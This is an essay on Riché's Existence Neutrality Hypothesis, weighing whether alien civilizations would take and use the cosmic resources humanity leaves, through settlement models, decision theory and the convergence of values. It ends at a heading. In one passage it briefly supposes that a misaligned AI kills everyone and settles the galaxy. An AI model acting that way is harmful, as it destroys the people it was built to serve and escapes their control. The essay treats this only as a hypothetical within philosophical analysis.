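# The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis: would other civilizations replace the value of humanity's future in space?

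## What the hypothesis claims and what it assumes

The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis concerns how much value the universe would lose if humanity never spread into space. Maxime Riché proposed it in 2025 in a series of posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites whose users discuss artificial intelligence, ethics and the long-run future. If a pandemic killed everyone this century, would the stars that humanity's descendants might have settled stay empty for billions of years, or would another civilization use them?

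Longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, have usually assumed that space would stay empty if humanity didn't settle it. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2021) suggests the opposite, that "if we don't populate the Milky Way galaxy, someone else will". The obvious objection is the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has made contact in such a vast and old universe. Modelling has not settled the question. In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden (2019) guessed that alien civilizations would on average occupy between 30% and 95% of space in humanity's absence, which is a very wide range but well above zero.

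### The three hypotheses

A space-faring civilization, in the sense that matters here, spreads beyond its home system and takes control of cosmic resources such as the energy of stars. It may be biological or artificial: an AI that outlived its makers and went on to settle the galaxy would count. Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, states three hypotheses about such civilizations:

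- Civ-Saturation Hypothesis: for the purpose of decisions, we should assume that others would eventually take most of the resources humanity would have taken in space, if humanity did not.
- Civ-Similarity Hypothesis: humanity's space-faring civilization would produce about as much expected value per unit of resources as others would.
- Existence Neutrality Hypothesis: both of these hold, so that whether humanity becomes space-faring matters little compared with how good its civilization is if it does.

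An example with invented numbers shows why the last of these depends on both of the others. Suppose humanity would settle 100 galaxies and produce one unit of value in each. If humanity dies out, and other civilizations settle 90 of those galaxies (a recovered share of 90%) and produce 0.9 units in each, they produce 81 units and the loss is 19. If they settle the same 90 galaxies but produce only 0.1 units in each, the loss is 91. If they produce one unit per galaxy, as humanity would, but reach only five galaxies, the loss is 95. In both of the last two cases, the loss is nearly as large as if no one replaced humanity.

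Riché sums up the comparison as a ratio, which can be called the neutrality ratio. It is the value of the future if humanity creates no space-faring civilization, divided by the value if humanity does create one. In the first case above, the ratio is 0.81. It appears in the last part of the series, *Longtermist Implications of the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, where Riché assumes for simplicity that both values are positive.

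The definitions have a small gap. The first two hypotheses imply that extinction would lose little value, but they do not imply that improving humanity's future civilization is worth much more than preventing extinction. That also depends on whether people today can change how such a civilization turns out. If they cannot, trying to improve it achieves as little as trying to prevent extinction.

In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, the sixth part of the series, Riché claims only that we know too little to move far from the assumption that human and alien civilizations are worth about the same in expectation. This claim, the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, doesn't require aliens to share human moral values. One commenter objected that people have at least some control over what humans do and none over what aliens do. Riché answered that the hypothesis compares expected totals, not what extra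 effort could add. That seems fair, and Riché's recommendation to work on the quality of humanity's future depends on people having some control over it anyway.

The same commenter, unpersuaded, asked whether releasing a misaligned AI, one whose goals depart from good values, would be much the same as letting another civilization take over. Riché thinks it would not, because humanity and the aliens are both draws from a pool of intelligent species, each with some chance of aligning the AI it builds. With a misaligned AI, the attempt at alignment has already failed. For the same reason, Riché does not count it as "extinction" if a misaligned AI kills everyone and then settles the galaxy. In that case, humanity has created a bad space-faring civilization.

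### Astronomical waste

The hypothesis conflicts with one of the founding arguments of longtermism. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that leaving space unsettled is an astronomical loss, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and that energy could support enormous numbers of good lives. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill report his conclusion that total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their sum of well-being, implies maximizing the chance that humanity ultimately settles space.

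The reachable universe is at stake, meaning the region a civilization could ever get to given the speed of light and cosmic expansion. Some galaxies are already outside it, and a ship that left today at nearly the speed of light would never reach them because the space in between grows too fast.

Riché writes in the first post, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, that the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis "somewhat contradicts" Bostrom's argument. The contradiction is only partial, because Riché accepts that the resources are vast and that what becomes of them matters enormously. They disagree about how much value those resources would have without humans. Bostrom's calculation counts a star without humans as worth nothing, which overstates the loss from extinction if another civilization would have settled that star.

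### Where the idea came from

Riché's first post quotes earlier remarks on the subject going back to 2015. In 2022, for example, Maxwell Tabarrok thought that, given evidence that intelligent life is common, longtermists should focus less on protecting humanity from every risk and more on volatile paths with a higher expected value. The fullest early statement of the idea came from an exchange between two Oxford philosophers.

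In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord (2023) drew the value of humanity as a curve over time and measured the value of the future as the area under it. Ord wrote that, in this model, the value of reducing existential risk scales with the entire size of humanity's long-term potential. When a reader asked about beings who would remain after human extinction, Ord explained that the curve represents only the value humanity affects through its choices, and that letting it drop to zero at extinction greatly simplifies the analysis.

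William MacAskill replied that the simplification might hide something. MacAskill wrote that one could reasonably hold that if Homo sapiens died out, there would be a 90% chance of another technological species evolving, a 90% chance of aliens settling the systems humanity would have settled, and similar value in either case. (If the two chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that neither happens.) Preventing extinction would then change "how interstellar resources are used, not whether they are used at all". In a companion comment, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill split the value of the future into its average value over time and its duration, and listed the existence of similarly good nonhuman civilizations as a reason to work on the average.

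MacAskill also considered the fast-expanding "grabby" civilizations in a model by the economist Robin Hanson. A civilization that spread at half the speed of light and used every star it passed would be grabby. Cosmic expansion alone carries about one five-billionth of the universe out of humanity's reach each year. MacAskill calculated that if humanity will meet grabby civilizations in about a billion years, it loses roughly a millionth of its accessible resources to them with each year of delay.

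Ord granted that aliens could change the analysis but had left them out because he thought humanity was more likely alone in the region it can affect, and because nobody knows which model of several interacting civilizations is best. The first reason fits his earlier work. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) had found that accounting for uncertainty about how life and intelligence arise leaves a substantial chance that there is nobody else in the observable universe. Ord still called the presence of aliens within humanity's reach "quite a plausible possibility" and thought some versions of it worth analysing.

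In August 2024 Riché asked forum readers what would follow for AI safety if alien civilizations were common and about as valuable as humanity's own. The first part of the series appeared on 21 February 2025 and the last on 20 March, during a week of debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether it is better, at the margin, to make extinction less likely or to make the future better if we survive. Toby Tremlett (2025) hosted a written discussion of that question among philosophers and researchers, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*.

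Riché planned nine parts, but the series page listed only seven in October 2025. The missing ones are part 7, on reasons for optimism about studying the hypothesis, and part 8, on a larger research project for which Riché was seeking funding. Neither part, nor any grant for the project, seems to have been made public since. The published estimates are therefore one person's first attempts. They include a best guess that other civilizations would recover 84% of humanity's resources, or 64% on more conservative assumptions.

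### Betting on a crowded universe

The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis may hold even if Ord is right that humanity is probably alone, because it is stated "for the purpose of decisions". Riché's claim is about which possible universe a person should bet on when choosing, and decision theory can make that differ from the universe the person thinks most likely.

Under causal decision theory, you judge an act only by what it causes. Under evidential decision theory, you also consider what it tells you about agents who decide as you do. For example, suppose two perfect duplicates of one person are in sealed rooms, each with a button that costs the presser $1 and gives the other $10. Pressing only causes the presser to lose $1, so a selfish causal reasoner doesn't press. A selfish evidential reasoner presses because the duplicate will make the same choice, which leaves them both $9 ahead.

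Exact copies are agents elsewhere in the universe who are physically identical to you, particle for particle, and so make the same choices. If the universe is large enough, you have such a copy on another Earth. Your copies' distant surroundings can differ from yours. Some copies may live in regions that aliens will eventually reach, and others in regions that aliens never will.

Riché holds that crowded universes contain orders of magnitude more of these copies than empty ones. Suppose a crowded universe and an empty one are equally probable, with 100 copies of you in the first and one in the second. If you regard yourself as choosing for all of them, 100 of your 101 simultaneous choices happen in the crowded universe. A person could agree with Ord that the empty universe is somewhat more probable and still base the decision mainly on the crowded one.

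The argument depends heavily on a contested piece of philosophy, as Riché acknowledges. Riché says that on causal decision theory the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis may be "pretty incorrect", and extinction really would leave around zero value. For the later calculations, Riché adopts what the series treats as the most conservative form of the evidential view, which is causal decision theory plus the assumption that you control your exact copies. Someone who rejects even this form has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

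### Aligned and space-faring, or aligned if space-faring

The practical implications of the series depend on a distinction between two probabilities. One reader of the first post asked what the difference was, and another found the passage impossible to understand.

Call humanity's space-faring civilization aligned if it follows something like ideal moral values, for instance the values people would hold after much more knowledge and reflection, and is capable of acting on them. P(aligned AND space-faring) is then the chance, out of all possible futures, that humanity both reaches space and does so with good values. P(aligned GIVEN space-faring) is the chance of good values counting only the futures in which humanity gets there. Riché's answer to the confused readers was a formula:

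P(aligned AND space-faring) = P(aligned GIVEN space-faring) × P(space-faring)

Numbers make it easier. Picture 100 equally likely futures. In 60 of them humanity becomes space-faring, and in 30 of those 60 its civilization is aligned. The first probability is 30% and the second is 50%. Here is what three imaginary policies would do to them:

| Policy | Space-faring futures | Aligned among them | P(aligned AND space-faring) | P(aligned GIVEN space-faring) |
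|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| Prevent 20 extinctions | 80 | 40 | 40% | 50% |
| Align 10 more civilizations | 60 | 40 | 40% | 67% |
| Keep 15 misaligned civilizations out of space | 45 | 30 | 30% | 67% |

If space stays empty without humanity, preventing extinctions and improving alignment are equally good, since each adds ten good futures, while keeping misaligned civilizations at home adds none. Now suppose that others settle whatever humanity leaves, and that they turn out aligned half the time, as humanity does. With no policy, humanity produces 30 good futures and others produce 20, for a total of 50. Preventing 20 extinctions changes these figures to 40 and 10, so the total is still 50. Aligning ten more civilizations gives 40 and 20, for a total of 60. Keeping the 15 misaligned civilizations at home now raises the total to 57.5, because others settle the space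 they leave. This is why Riché wants longtermists to focus on the conditional probability if the hypothesis holds.

### Whom the argument is for

Riché is writing for impartial longtermists, who give the far future great weight and do not favour human interests or values just because they are human. Riché explained to a commenter that if there are moral truths, impartiality means looking for the best values to pursue. If there are none, it means that someone who values a thing only because humans value it should also value what aliens value only because their species does. Many people will not accept that, and they can reject the hypothesis even if they accept its astronomy.

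The later calculations assume classical total utilitarianism, on which twice as many equally good galaxies are worth twice as much. MacAskill questioned this assumption in the discussion Tremlett hosted. A large, happy and peaceful society might never leave the solar system and end with the Sun in about five billion years. Because humanity could affect some 10^22 stars, total utilitarianism implies that this society would achieve less than one part in 10^22 of what was possible. MacAskill found that very hard to believe, though he admitted that the alternatives also have serious problems. For anyone who shares his doubt, counting how many galaxies each civilization would take is a poor guide to how bad extinction would be.

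An astrobiologist commenting on the first post objected more bluntly that the density of alien civilizations is far too speculative a basis for deciding where to donate millions of dollars. Another commenter replied that distrusting a best guess does not justify setting the aliens' contribution to zero. That reply is correct, but it doesn't help Riché much, because the same commenter also suggested that we may be unable to say whether any intervention on extinction risk does good or harm overall. Riché maintains that uncertainty strengthens the hypotheses, because the less we know about what sets humanity apart, the more we should treat it as typical, and the wider the range of possible alien densities, the more the copies in crowded universes count. Both steps rest on assumptions that the astrobiologist did not have to accept.

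None of this weakens the ordinary reasons for preventing a catastrophe. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* concedes that near-term justifications for work on nuclear and biological risks would remain, and they are strong. US agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, and MacAskill calculated from this that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a disaster that killed them all. Tremlett doubted that a figure meant for much smaller trade-offs applies at this scale. Even with a tenth of that figure, the sum would exceed $100 billion, without counting future people or resources in space.

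## Evidence from models of how civilizations spread: how much would others take?

How much other civilizations would take in humanity's absence depends on how many there are and when they set out. Riché starts with a model that leaves out timing. All civilizations appear at the same moment, in random places, and spread at the speed of light. The only variable is the density, D, which is the number of potential space-faring civilizations per reachable universe. "Potential" civilizations include those that would have arisen if another civilization hadn't occupied their planet first.

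If civilizations are placed at random, the chance that none can reach a given point is e^(-D), so together they reach a share 1 - e^(-D) of all space. If one more civilization appears, e^(-D) is also the share of its reachable region that only it can reach. Rivals can reach the rest too, and the civilization that starts nearest to a point gets there first. Averaged over the possible numbers of rivals, the newcomer takes a share (1 - e^(-D))/D of its region. The recovered share is the part of this that a rival would have reached later.

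| D | Someone reaches | Only the newcomer could reach | Newcomer takes | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 63% | 42% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 32% | 84% |

Riché gives the second and third columns, and the last two follow from the same assumptions. Riché also treats e^(-D) as the share of its resources that would be lost if the newcomer never appeared, which at D = 3 would mean a loss of 5%. But that 5% is a share of what the newcomer could reach, and it would take only 32%. As a share of what it would take, the loss is 16%. (The match between the table's 84% and Riché's best guess is a coincidence.)

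### Finnveden's simulation

Real civilizations would start at different times. In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden used an estimate of how fast Earth-like planets have formed over cosmic history and assumed that a civilization typically takes about 4.55 billion years to appear on one, as ours did. Civilizations in the model spread at 80% of the speed of light. The main unknown was the fraction of these planets that ever produce a civilization able to cross between galaxies. For each possible fraction, Finnveden simulated the expansion 500 times on about 100,000 random points, representing about 400 billion galaxies. The final averages give more weight to universes with more copies of humanity.

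On average, others arrive first at 95% of the space humanity could reach, leaving humanity 5%. Riché conservatively estimates that if humanity never left home, others would eventually reach 64% of that 5%, and the rest would stay empty. The 64% fell to 49% when Finnveden assumed that habitable planets formed early and civilizations developed quickly, and rose to 81% when both were assumed to come late.

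### Hanson's deadline and Cook's reply

Hanson's 2021 model gives a reason to expect other civilizations without relying on copies. It starts from "hard steps", evolutionary transitions so unlikely that they would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one. If intelligence needs n hard steps, the chance that it has appeared by time t grows as t^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is about a million times as likely to produce intelligence as one that stays habitable for 5 billion. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so if their planets are habitable, most civilizations should arise long after today, which would make humanity strangely early.

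Hanson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of grabby aliens* (2021), argues that no new civilization can arise once grabby civilizations have filled space, so any civilization able to ask about its timing must be early. Durham University's *Scientists’ model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) reports the team's estimate that such aliens appear once per million galaxies, already hold about half of space, and will meet our descendants in roughly a billion years. If that is right, even a causal decision theorist should expect others to take much of what humanity leaves.

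In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Tristan Cook rebuilt the model with wide uncertainty about eight quantities, including the number of hard steps, the speed of expansion and the longest time a planet can stay habitable, and could not reproduce Hanson's result. Reasoning as Hanson's team had, as if humanity were a random pick from all civilizations at its stage, Cook found an 85% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. A simpler explanation than grabby aliens for why humanity seems early is that planets around small, long-lived stars may be uninhabitable, in which case few civilizations will come later and humanity isn't early. Someone certain that those planets can support advanced life should side with Hanson.

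Cook also objected that Hanson's team had estimated the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with similar planets, but then called humanity early by comparing it with life on all planets. In a later exchange with Hanson, Cook maintained this objection but granted that the difficulty of particular evolutionary steps is a separate reason to expect more than three hard steps. Cook also conceded that it had been naive to leave this out of the model's starting assumptions. So it is still unresolved whether humanity's timing is evidence of aliens.

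Cook's other main calculation does count copies, weighting each universe by its probability, the number of our copies whose civilizations become grabby, and the resources those civilizations take. The weight on humanity being alone then falls from 85% to 0.2%, and a total utilitarian should act as if there were around 40 grabby civilizations per reachable universe. An average utilitarian, who cares about average rather than total well-being, should count the same copies but still act as if humanity were alone, with a weight of 89% on that case. This is because humanity's descendants would be too small a part of the population in a crowded universe to change the average much.

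### What the 84% measures

Riché's best guess of 84% comes from Cook's calculation for total utilitarians. Cook's text doesn't state that number, and Riché estimated it by measuring areas in pixels on a plot Cook published. In a review of density models, Riché describes the 84% as the share of the resources humanity *could reach* that others could reach too, but in the evaluation of the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, he describes it as the share of the resources humanity *would take* that others would recover.

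In Finnveden's simulation, without humanity, others would end up with about 98% of the region humanity could reach, but only 64% of the part humanity would have taken.

One of Cook's footnotes, about a related plot, mentions the volumes that a human civilization "could expand into". This supports the first reading but doesn't settle it. Cook gave Riché feedback on the series, so the second may still be right. If the first is right, the recovered share is lower than 84%. In a universe that Cook describes as especially important for a total utilitarian's decisions, humanity takes about 49% of the volume it would have had without competitors. If only humanity could reach 16% of that volume, the loss is 16/49, or about a third, of what humanity takes, and the recovered share is about 67%. This is one illustrative universe, not Cook's average, but it suggests that Riché's best guess could be close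 to the conservative estimate.

### Why the weights matter so much

Both estimates depend on counting copies. Without that step, Riché puts the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis at no more than 1% correct on Finnveden's figures and no more than 50% correct on Cook's. These limits are roughly the probabilities, before counting copies, that D is above 3. The 1% limit is so low because Finnveden deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions about how often life begins.

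Riché's simple model can show the effect of the weights. Say two universes are equally likely, one with D = 0.01 and one with D = 3. Humanity would take 99.5% of its reachable region in the first and 32% in the second, which is 131 points in total. The share of the region that no other civilization could reach is 99% in the first and 5% in the second, or 104 points. Without humanity, 104 of the 131 points would be lost, so others would recover about 21%. But a universe with 300 times as many civilizations should contain about 300 times as many copies of us, which is a reason to multiply each universe's weight by D. The recovered share then becomes 83%, with the same physics and the same probabilities.

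This example ignores the fact that we see no aliens. Our exact copies see none either, and in a very crowded universe few civilizations see an empty sky, because others have usually arrived before they could evolve. Finnveden calculates how crowded a universe must be to contain the most copies of us. Let f be the fraction of planets that produce a spreading civilization, and N the number of planets from which one could have reached us by now. The number of copies would grow in proportion to f if nobody arrived first, but the chance that nobody has arrived is about e^(-Nf). The number of copies who see an empty sky is therefore roughly proportional to f × e^(-Nf). This is largest when Nf = 1, where we would have expected about one visit so far.

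In the example with two universes, the fact that we see no aliens makes little difference unless seeing none is very rare at D = 3. If only a third of our would-be copies there saw no aliens, the recovered share would be 82%. It would fall back to 21% only if one in 300 did.

Finnveden points out that the self-indication assumption leads to the same decisions as evidential decision theory. Under this assumption, a universe is more probable the more observers like you it contains. A causal decision theorist who accepts it should believe that the universe is crowded, and gets Finnveden's 64% without claiming to control any copies. Riché's statement that the hypothesis is mostly wrong on causal decision theory therefore holds only for people who also reject the self-indication assumption. Many do, and Finnveden notes that no consensus has emerged.

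### Newer evidence on density

For a causal reasoner who rejects the self-indication assumption, the result depends on how common civilizations are by ordinary estimates. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* gave a 38% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, argue that this estimate ignores the observation that humanity exists. If the expected number of communicating civilizations in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 - e^(-n). That chance is below 5% when n is under 0.051, so they rule out smaller values at 95% confidence. In their reconstruction of the earlier study, the share of possibilities with n below one falls from 26% to 2.4%.

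The physicist Brandon Carter argued that we cannot infer from our existence how easily life begins, since we could not have observed anything else. Baak and Snoek follow a recent reply that we should ask how probable the evidence was before it occurred. For example, a coin that has landed heads many times in a row is probably unfair, even though the tosses are over. But the coin differs from our existence because we could have observed tails. Carter's argument still seems to hold if the universe extends far beyond what we can observe, because civilizations will then exist somewhere even if they are extremely rare, and each will find at least itself in its own observable universe.

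Even if Baak and Snoek are right, their limit gives little support to the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis. They count civilizations that send detectable signals, including any that never spread. The reachable universe also has only about 4.5% of the observable universe's volume, so one civilization per observable universe means D = 0.045 and a recovered share of about 2% in the simple model.

### Does uncertainty favour the hypothesis?

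Riché's claim that uncertainty strengthens the hypothesis requires the range of possible densities to include one civilization per reachable universe. Adding two more equally likely universes to the example above, a nearly empty one with D = 0.0001 and a packed one with D = 300, tests the claim. If copies count, the recovered share rises from 83% to 92%. If they don't, it falls from 21% to 12%, because humanity takes almost everything in the added empty universe and almost nothing in the packed one. The claim is therefore true only for someone who already accepts the weighting. Even then, the gain here comes entirely from the universe with D = 300, where almost no copy would see an empty sky.

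Riché makes a similar argument about decision theory, and admits that it is not fully rigorous. Suppose you are 90% confident in causal decision theory and 10% confident in evidential decision theory, and you have 1,000 exact copies. An act that does one unit of good by causal standards does 1,000 units by evidential standards. Multiplying by your confidence in each theory gives 0.9 units from the causal view and 100 from the evidential view. You should therefore choose almost exactly as an evidential reasoner would, even though you think the evidential view is probably wrong.

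The wager shouldn't add the two numbers together, because in causal decision theory the copies' good deeds give you no reason to act. They aren't a large benefit with a small chance of being yours. If we instead scale the two theories so that the same amount is at stake on each, the one with 90% probability determines the choice. The argument also proves too much, since it would let any theory, however implausible, determine your decisions if the stakes under it were high enough. In an infinite universe the number of copies may be infinite, and then the sums are undefined. The wager might persuade someone who is nearly undecided between the theories, but it gives a confident causal reasoner only a weak reason to act differently.

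### Late arrivals, dying stars and successors

The recovered share also depends on when humanity starts expanding relative to other civilizations. A civilization that starts very late gets only the gaps that nobody else could reach, and those gaps would stay empty without it. Riché attributes the recovered share of only 64% to Earth forming later than most habitable planets in Finnveden's model. Riché estimates the share would be about 98% if humanity were by far the first to start, and zero if it were by far the last. In Cook's illustrative universe, humanity ends up larger than about 80% of grabby civilizations, which suggests an early start and may partly explain Cook's higher figure.

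Resources may also decay before anyone else arrives. Riché guesses that the delay could be anywhere from nothing to 40 billion years or more, while a star like the Sun lasts about 10 billion years. His rough calculation gives a 50% chance that the most valuable resources are dark energy, dark matter or free gas, which decay slowly or not at all, and a 20% chance that a new civilization arises on Earth soon enough to prevent much loss. In the remaining 30% of cases, about a fifth of the resources decay. The average loss is 6%, which lowers the recovered share from 84% to 79%. This result is sensitive to the 50% guess. If stars are the only usable resource and the other two possibilities keep their relative odds, the loss doubles to 12% and the recovered share falls to 74%.

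The possibility of a new civilization evolving on Earth deserves more attention than just a place in that calculation, because it doesn't depend on aliens or copies. Earth should stay habitable for another one or two billion years. A pandemic that killed every human would leave complex cells, animals and other primates in place, so evolution would not have to repeat all its hard steps. The delay would also make little difference to how much space the new civilization could reach. Cook calculates that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light would lose about 0.0000019% of its reachable volume if it waited 100 years. At that rate, successors who set out 100 million years from now would lose about 2%.

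Riché's split of the last 50% implies a 40% chance that Earth would produce such successors. If that were right, the recovered share would be close to 40% even in an otherwise empty universe, far above the 1% limit from Finnveden's figures. The 40% estimate is only a guess, since nobody knows whether human-level intelligence is a hard step, and it applies only to disasters that spare most other life.

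### If other civilizations choose as we do

Riché suspects that 84% is too low because our choices may be correlated with those of many civilizations besides exact copies of ours. A commenter on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* had noted that a total utilitarian who reasons this way should care about everyone who thinks similarly, even if they evolved in different circumstances. Some of them could have appeared at other times or be able to see other civilizations, so crowded universes would count for more.

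If the neighbours who would replace us decide as we do, they may neglect the same dangers and die out too. This problem comes from correlation between the decisions of civilizations that aren't exact copies of each other. Exact copies are so far away that they could never compete for the same galaxies. In the simple model with D = 3, others recover 84% of what a single missing civilization would have taken, but if 90% of civilizations disappear together, the survivors recover only 19% of what that group would have taken.

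The recovered share stays high when a choice changes extinction risk only slightly, even if every civilization makes the same choice, because civilizations that choose alike can still have different fates. Suppose every civilization spends a little more on safety and cuts its risk of extinction from 11% to 10%. Without that spending, about 89% of the neighbours of each civilization it saves would still have survived, and they would have taken most of that civilization's space. The recovered share collapses only if the shared choice determines whether most civilizations survive, as it might if they all faced the same dangerous technology and either nearly all handled it well or nearly all failed to.

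## Evidence from life on Earth: would others use the resources as well?

Nobody has observed another civilization, and humanity isn't space-faring yet, so the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis compares two things for which there are no data. Riché relies instead on a prior, an assumption held until evidence changes it, and on reasoning from a single example about how civilizations develop.

The prior comes from the mediocrity principle, by which we assume humanity is typical of its kind unless we have information that sets it apart. Riché accepts that humans may be unusual in some ways but thinks this should barely change the estimate, because nobody knows how a species' traits affect what its descendants do with galaxies billions of years later. Suppose we learned that humans are more compassionate than about 98% of intelligent species, or two standard deviations above average. If the correlation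 between a founding species' compassion and the value its civilization eventually produces were 0.01, we should raise our estimate of the value humanity's civilization will produce by only 0.02 standard deviations.

But a weak correlation can go with a large difference in expected value. Suppose a civilization's future is worth one unit if it goes very well and almost nothing otherwise, and the chance of it going very well is 2% with human founders and 1% with alien ones. In an equal mix of the two, knowing who the founders were would explain less than 0.2% of the variation in outcomes, yet humanity's civilization would be worth twice as much in expectation. So Riché's argument from uncertainty works well if most civilizations produce broadly similar amounts of value, but not if nearly all value comes from rare successes.

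### Seven contests

In the sixth part of the series, Riché also argues that the founders of space-faring civilizations are more alike than intelligent aliens in general. He considers only the "shapers" of each civilization, the smallest group whose traits would provide 80% of the predictive power of knowing everyone's. On Earth, these might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or the top 10,000 if power is more spread out. He weights each civilization by the resources its descendants take.

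Shapers, in Riché's account, are the winners of a series of contests in which the winner takes most of what is at stake.

| Contest between | Likely winner, according to Riché |
|---|---|
| Biochemistries | Life based on carbon and water |
| Planets | Planets that stay habitable for billions of years, with some variation in climate |
| Species | Large-brained, land-dwelling predators that learn from each other |
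| Regions | Populous areas with energy, coasts or navigable rivers |
| Political systems | Prosperous states that value science and economic freedom |
| Companies | Large technology firms that can invest in AI |
| Individuals | Very able, wealthy or influential people close to the first superintelligent AIs |

The argument is clearest for competition between biochemistries. Estimates of how often life leads to a civilization are uncertain by 40 orders of magnitude or more. If two biochemistries each had a rate drawn independently from a range that wide, with every order of magnitude equally likely, there would be about a 90% chance that one was over 100 times as common as the other. The more common kind would also tend to appear earlier and take most of the space before the other arrived. The two rates probably aren't independent, since both kinds of life need suitable planets, but one chemistry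 could still plausibly dominate. We can infer very little about values from this, however, since bonobos, killer whales and humans all have the same biochemistry.

Political systems are more relevant to values. Riché claims that the first states to create a space-faring civilization will be technologically advanced and rich, that these qualities go with economic freedom, and that economic freedom goes with political freedom. If so, the shapers on many planets might come from fairly free societies. But the Soviet Union, which had little of either freedom, launched the first satellite and put the first person into orbit. Riché also assumes that "the powerful will exploit the weak and export their culture", so competition between states may select for willingness to dominate as much as for love of liberty.

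That is compatible with the hypothesis, which requires civilizations to be alike but not to be good. But a contest only selects for traits that help to win it. Two states could be equally good at science and still disagree about whether animals matter, or whether it is good to create additional happy people. Such disagreements have little effect on who builds the first superintelligent AI, but might have an enormous effect on what the winner does with a galaxy.

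We also have only one planet to look at, so it is hard to know how much of its history would repeat elsewhere. Riché counts Mesopotamia, India and China among the regions whose geography gave them an early start, but industrialization began in Britain. We can't say whether the same regions would lead if Earth's history were rerun.

### Cooperation and self-destruction

Unrelated species often evolve similar solutions to similar problems, as birds and bats did with wings. Riché suggests that minds and societies converge too. Any animal that has to find food and avoid injury might evolve something like pleasure and suffering. In 2006, the biologist Martin Nowak described five general causes of cooperation: animals help their relatives, return favours, protect their reputations and support others in tight-knit networks, and cooperative groups outcompete other groups. Economic life adds similar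 pressures. A society that builds anything large must stop people from enjoying the benefits without contributing, and anyone who delegates work needs some way to keep the other party honest.

In the discussion Tremlett hosted, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen found it reasonably plausible that evolution does not tend to repeat technological culture that accumulates over generations. This would make successors on Earth less likely if humanity died out, but it wouldn't make space-faring civilizations less alike, because they would all have needed such a culture to reach space.

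A bigger limitation is that most of these pressures favour fair treatment of relatives, partners and rivals who can return a favour or retaliate. They give much less protection to those who can do neither. Humans cooperate in groups of millions and still keep billions of animals in factory farms. If a space-faring civilization creates vast numbers of digital minds with no power, its norms about honest trade may not reveal how it will treat them.

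Some civilizations never reach space because they destroy themselves, stagnate economically or lose the intelligence to do so. Riché expects these failures to remove civilizations that cooperate badly or remain able to destroy themselves for a long time, though the effect is probably weaker than that of the contests. One of the proposed failures works against peaceful societies, because a culture without competition might drift until it can no longer sustain progress.

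These failures could support Riché's conclusion in a way the series doesn't discuss. If humanity survives only because somebody prevented a catastrophe, it would otherwise have failed too. If failure is a sign of poor cooperation, the futures added by preventing extinction may be somewhat worse than those of a typical space-faring civilization.

Riché describes all this as a short case for similarity and states that it does not review the arguments against it.

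### The estimate of 95% to 99%

In the final post, *Longtermist Implications of the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché guesses that other civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as humanity's. The 50% interval runs from 90% to 105%, and the 80% interval from 25% to 200%.

Riché made this guess after about a hundred hours of study, and gives two reasons for putting it so close to one: great uncertainty shrinks the estimated differences between civilizations, and the arguments on each side seem about equally credible and important. But the account of contests and convergence doesn't produce a percentage, and the narrow 50% interval is hard to justify from either reason. If a few large considerations happen to balance, a modest change in one could move the ratio well outside that interval.

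### Are humans unusually compassionate?

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argued in 2015 that an alien civilization that replaced ours would plausibly be less compassionate overall, because humans value compassion a lot and a random species probably values something else more. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes his comparison with other animals, in which bonobos in our place might have been kinder, but chimpanzees or killer whales would probably have been much less kind.

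Tomasik added that he was asking the question at all because humans are outliers in compassion. This is a problem for the mediocrity principle. If only fairly compassionate species ask whether other civilizations would use space's resources well, our asking is evidence that we are not a random draw from all civilizations.

Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that a species must learn to cooperate before it can settle space, so those that succeed should be relatively moral or peaceful. Tomasik replied that authoritarian rule, or loyalty to one's own group, could also stop infighting. That seems right to me, because empires have often kept internal peace without being kind to outsiders.

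Anthony DiGiovanni (2021), whom Riché also quotes, found the record mixed. Humans have extended moral concern from their tribes to other people and, in part, to animals. They have also committed genocides, expanded factory farming exponentially, and shown more planned aggression than is usual for primates. DiGiovanni concluded that arguments on either side will probably not be robust with a sample of one, and that this arguably favours improving the quality of future lives over raising or lowering the probability of extinction.

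Factors other than compassion also affect how much suffering a civilization causes. Tomasik pointed out that human descendants might run more computations that we would count as suffering than aliens would, because the minds involved would be more like ours. DiGiovanni made the related point that aliens whose values have nothing to do with ours would tend to create less of what we value, but also less of what we think is terrible. Suppose humanity's civilization produced ten units of happiness and nine of suffering per galaxy, and an alien one produced five and three. The aliens would create half as much happiness, but their happiness would exceed their suffering by two units per galaxy, compared with one for humanity.

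### Whose values count?

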